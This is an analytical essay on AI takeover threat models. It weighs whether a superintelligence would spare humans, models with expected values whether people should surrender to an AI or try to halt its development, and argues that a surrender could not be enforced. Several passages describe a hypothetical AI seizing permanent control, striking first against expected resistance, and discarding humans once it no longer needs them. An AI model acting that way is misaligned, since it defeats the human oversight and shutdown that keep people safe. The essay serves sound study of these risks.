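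In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky replied to the argument that a superintelligence would spare us because it would give up so little by doing so. Earth catches about one part in two billion of the sun's light. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and billionaires don't give $77 to everyone who would like it. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible would want ours too. This shows that wealth alone doesn't produce generosity, but it doesn't fully answer Christiano, whose argument also relied on the AI caring about us slightly.

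Soares made a different objection, that an AI's slight concern for us might not take the form we'd want. It could care a little about something that resembles human wellbeing and satisfy that concern with creatures it finds more convenient than us, much as people who are fond of wolves have bred pugs.

Extreme pessimists who think training produces goals unrelated to human ones should give these hopes less weight than Christiano does. But they can't easily dismiss them altogether, since a trace of concern for humans is a much weaker requirement than alignment.

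### Surrender as a bargain

Suppose, then, that people have a 40% chance of being spared if they fight an AI takeover and a 60% chance if they yield. Let life under the AI be half as good as life without it, so that it is worth 5 and extinction is worth 0. Yielding is worth 3. If people first attempt a halt that holds with probability h, and fight if it fails, they can expect

10h + 2(1 − h).

This is more than 3 if h is above 12.5%, so a pessimist who gives the halt a 5% chance seems to have a reason to surrender now.

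But people who attempt a halt don't have to fight if it fails. They can yield then, when an AI that they plainly can't beat exists. That plan is worth

10h + 3(1 − h),

which is more than 3 whenever the halt has any chance at all, if the attempt itself does no harm. With h at 5%, it comes to 3.35. Surrendering now would match it only if doing so early raised the chance of being spared from 60% to 67%.

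An inevitable takeover seems a poor reason to hand over power. Before a superintelligence exists, there is nobody to surrender to, and giving up means letting developers build one. An AI's attitude to us would depend on how its training turned out, and training seems unlikely to make it grateful to people who opposed a treaty in 2026. A better argument is that, just before a takeover, an AI that expected people to resist might strike first, so a known willingness to yield could save lives. But that willingness would also make a takeover less risky to attempt.

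A surrender to an AI would also be hard to enforce. When one country surrenders to another, the winner has some reason to keep its promises, because it may need other enemies to surrender later or may lose the next war. An AI with permanent control of the world would face neither possibility. It would gain little from people's surrender once it no longer needed their power stations, chip factories and cooperation. People have the most to bargain with before then, when they may still be able to shut it down.

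Companies may still do well by going along with AI. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who says that "trading with the future of the machine world" has been the best predictor of success for decades. That may be true of the technology business, but the profits come from systems that people still control, so they aren't evidence of how a superintelligence would treat the companies that had worked with it.

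### What people can't take back

People who lose power to an AI they can't control can't expect to get it back. Alexander makes a similar point about human dictators with armies of machines: the defenders of freedom have to win every time, because a dictator has to win only once. An aligned AI might be different, since it would presumably give power back if people asked, but they would still have to be able to form their own opinions and ask.

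Handing particular tasks to AI is less final than letting it govern. Amodei distinguishes AI that governs from AI that drives a car or designs a drug, and people can go back to driving cars themselves if some of them still know how. The danger is that people delegate so many tasks, one by one, that they no longer know how to manage without the AI. A pessimist who wants to keep the option of stopping should care about this long before anyone proposes an AI government.

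Waiting preserves the choice only for as long as a halt holds. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each year of learning whether some AI would make a good successor. If the halt has a 1% chance each year of breaking down, they have about an 84% chance of finding out before it does, but if that yearly risk is 5%, their chance falls to about 51%. If the halt breaks down first, people face the takeover they were told was inevitable. With the 5% risk, this happens after about ten years on average, during which they could still have decided otherwise.
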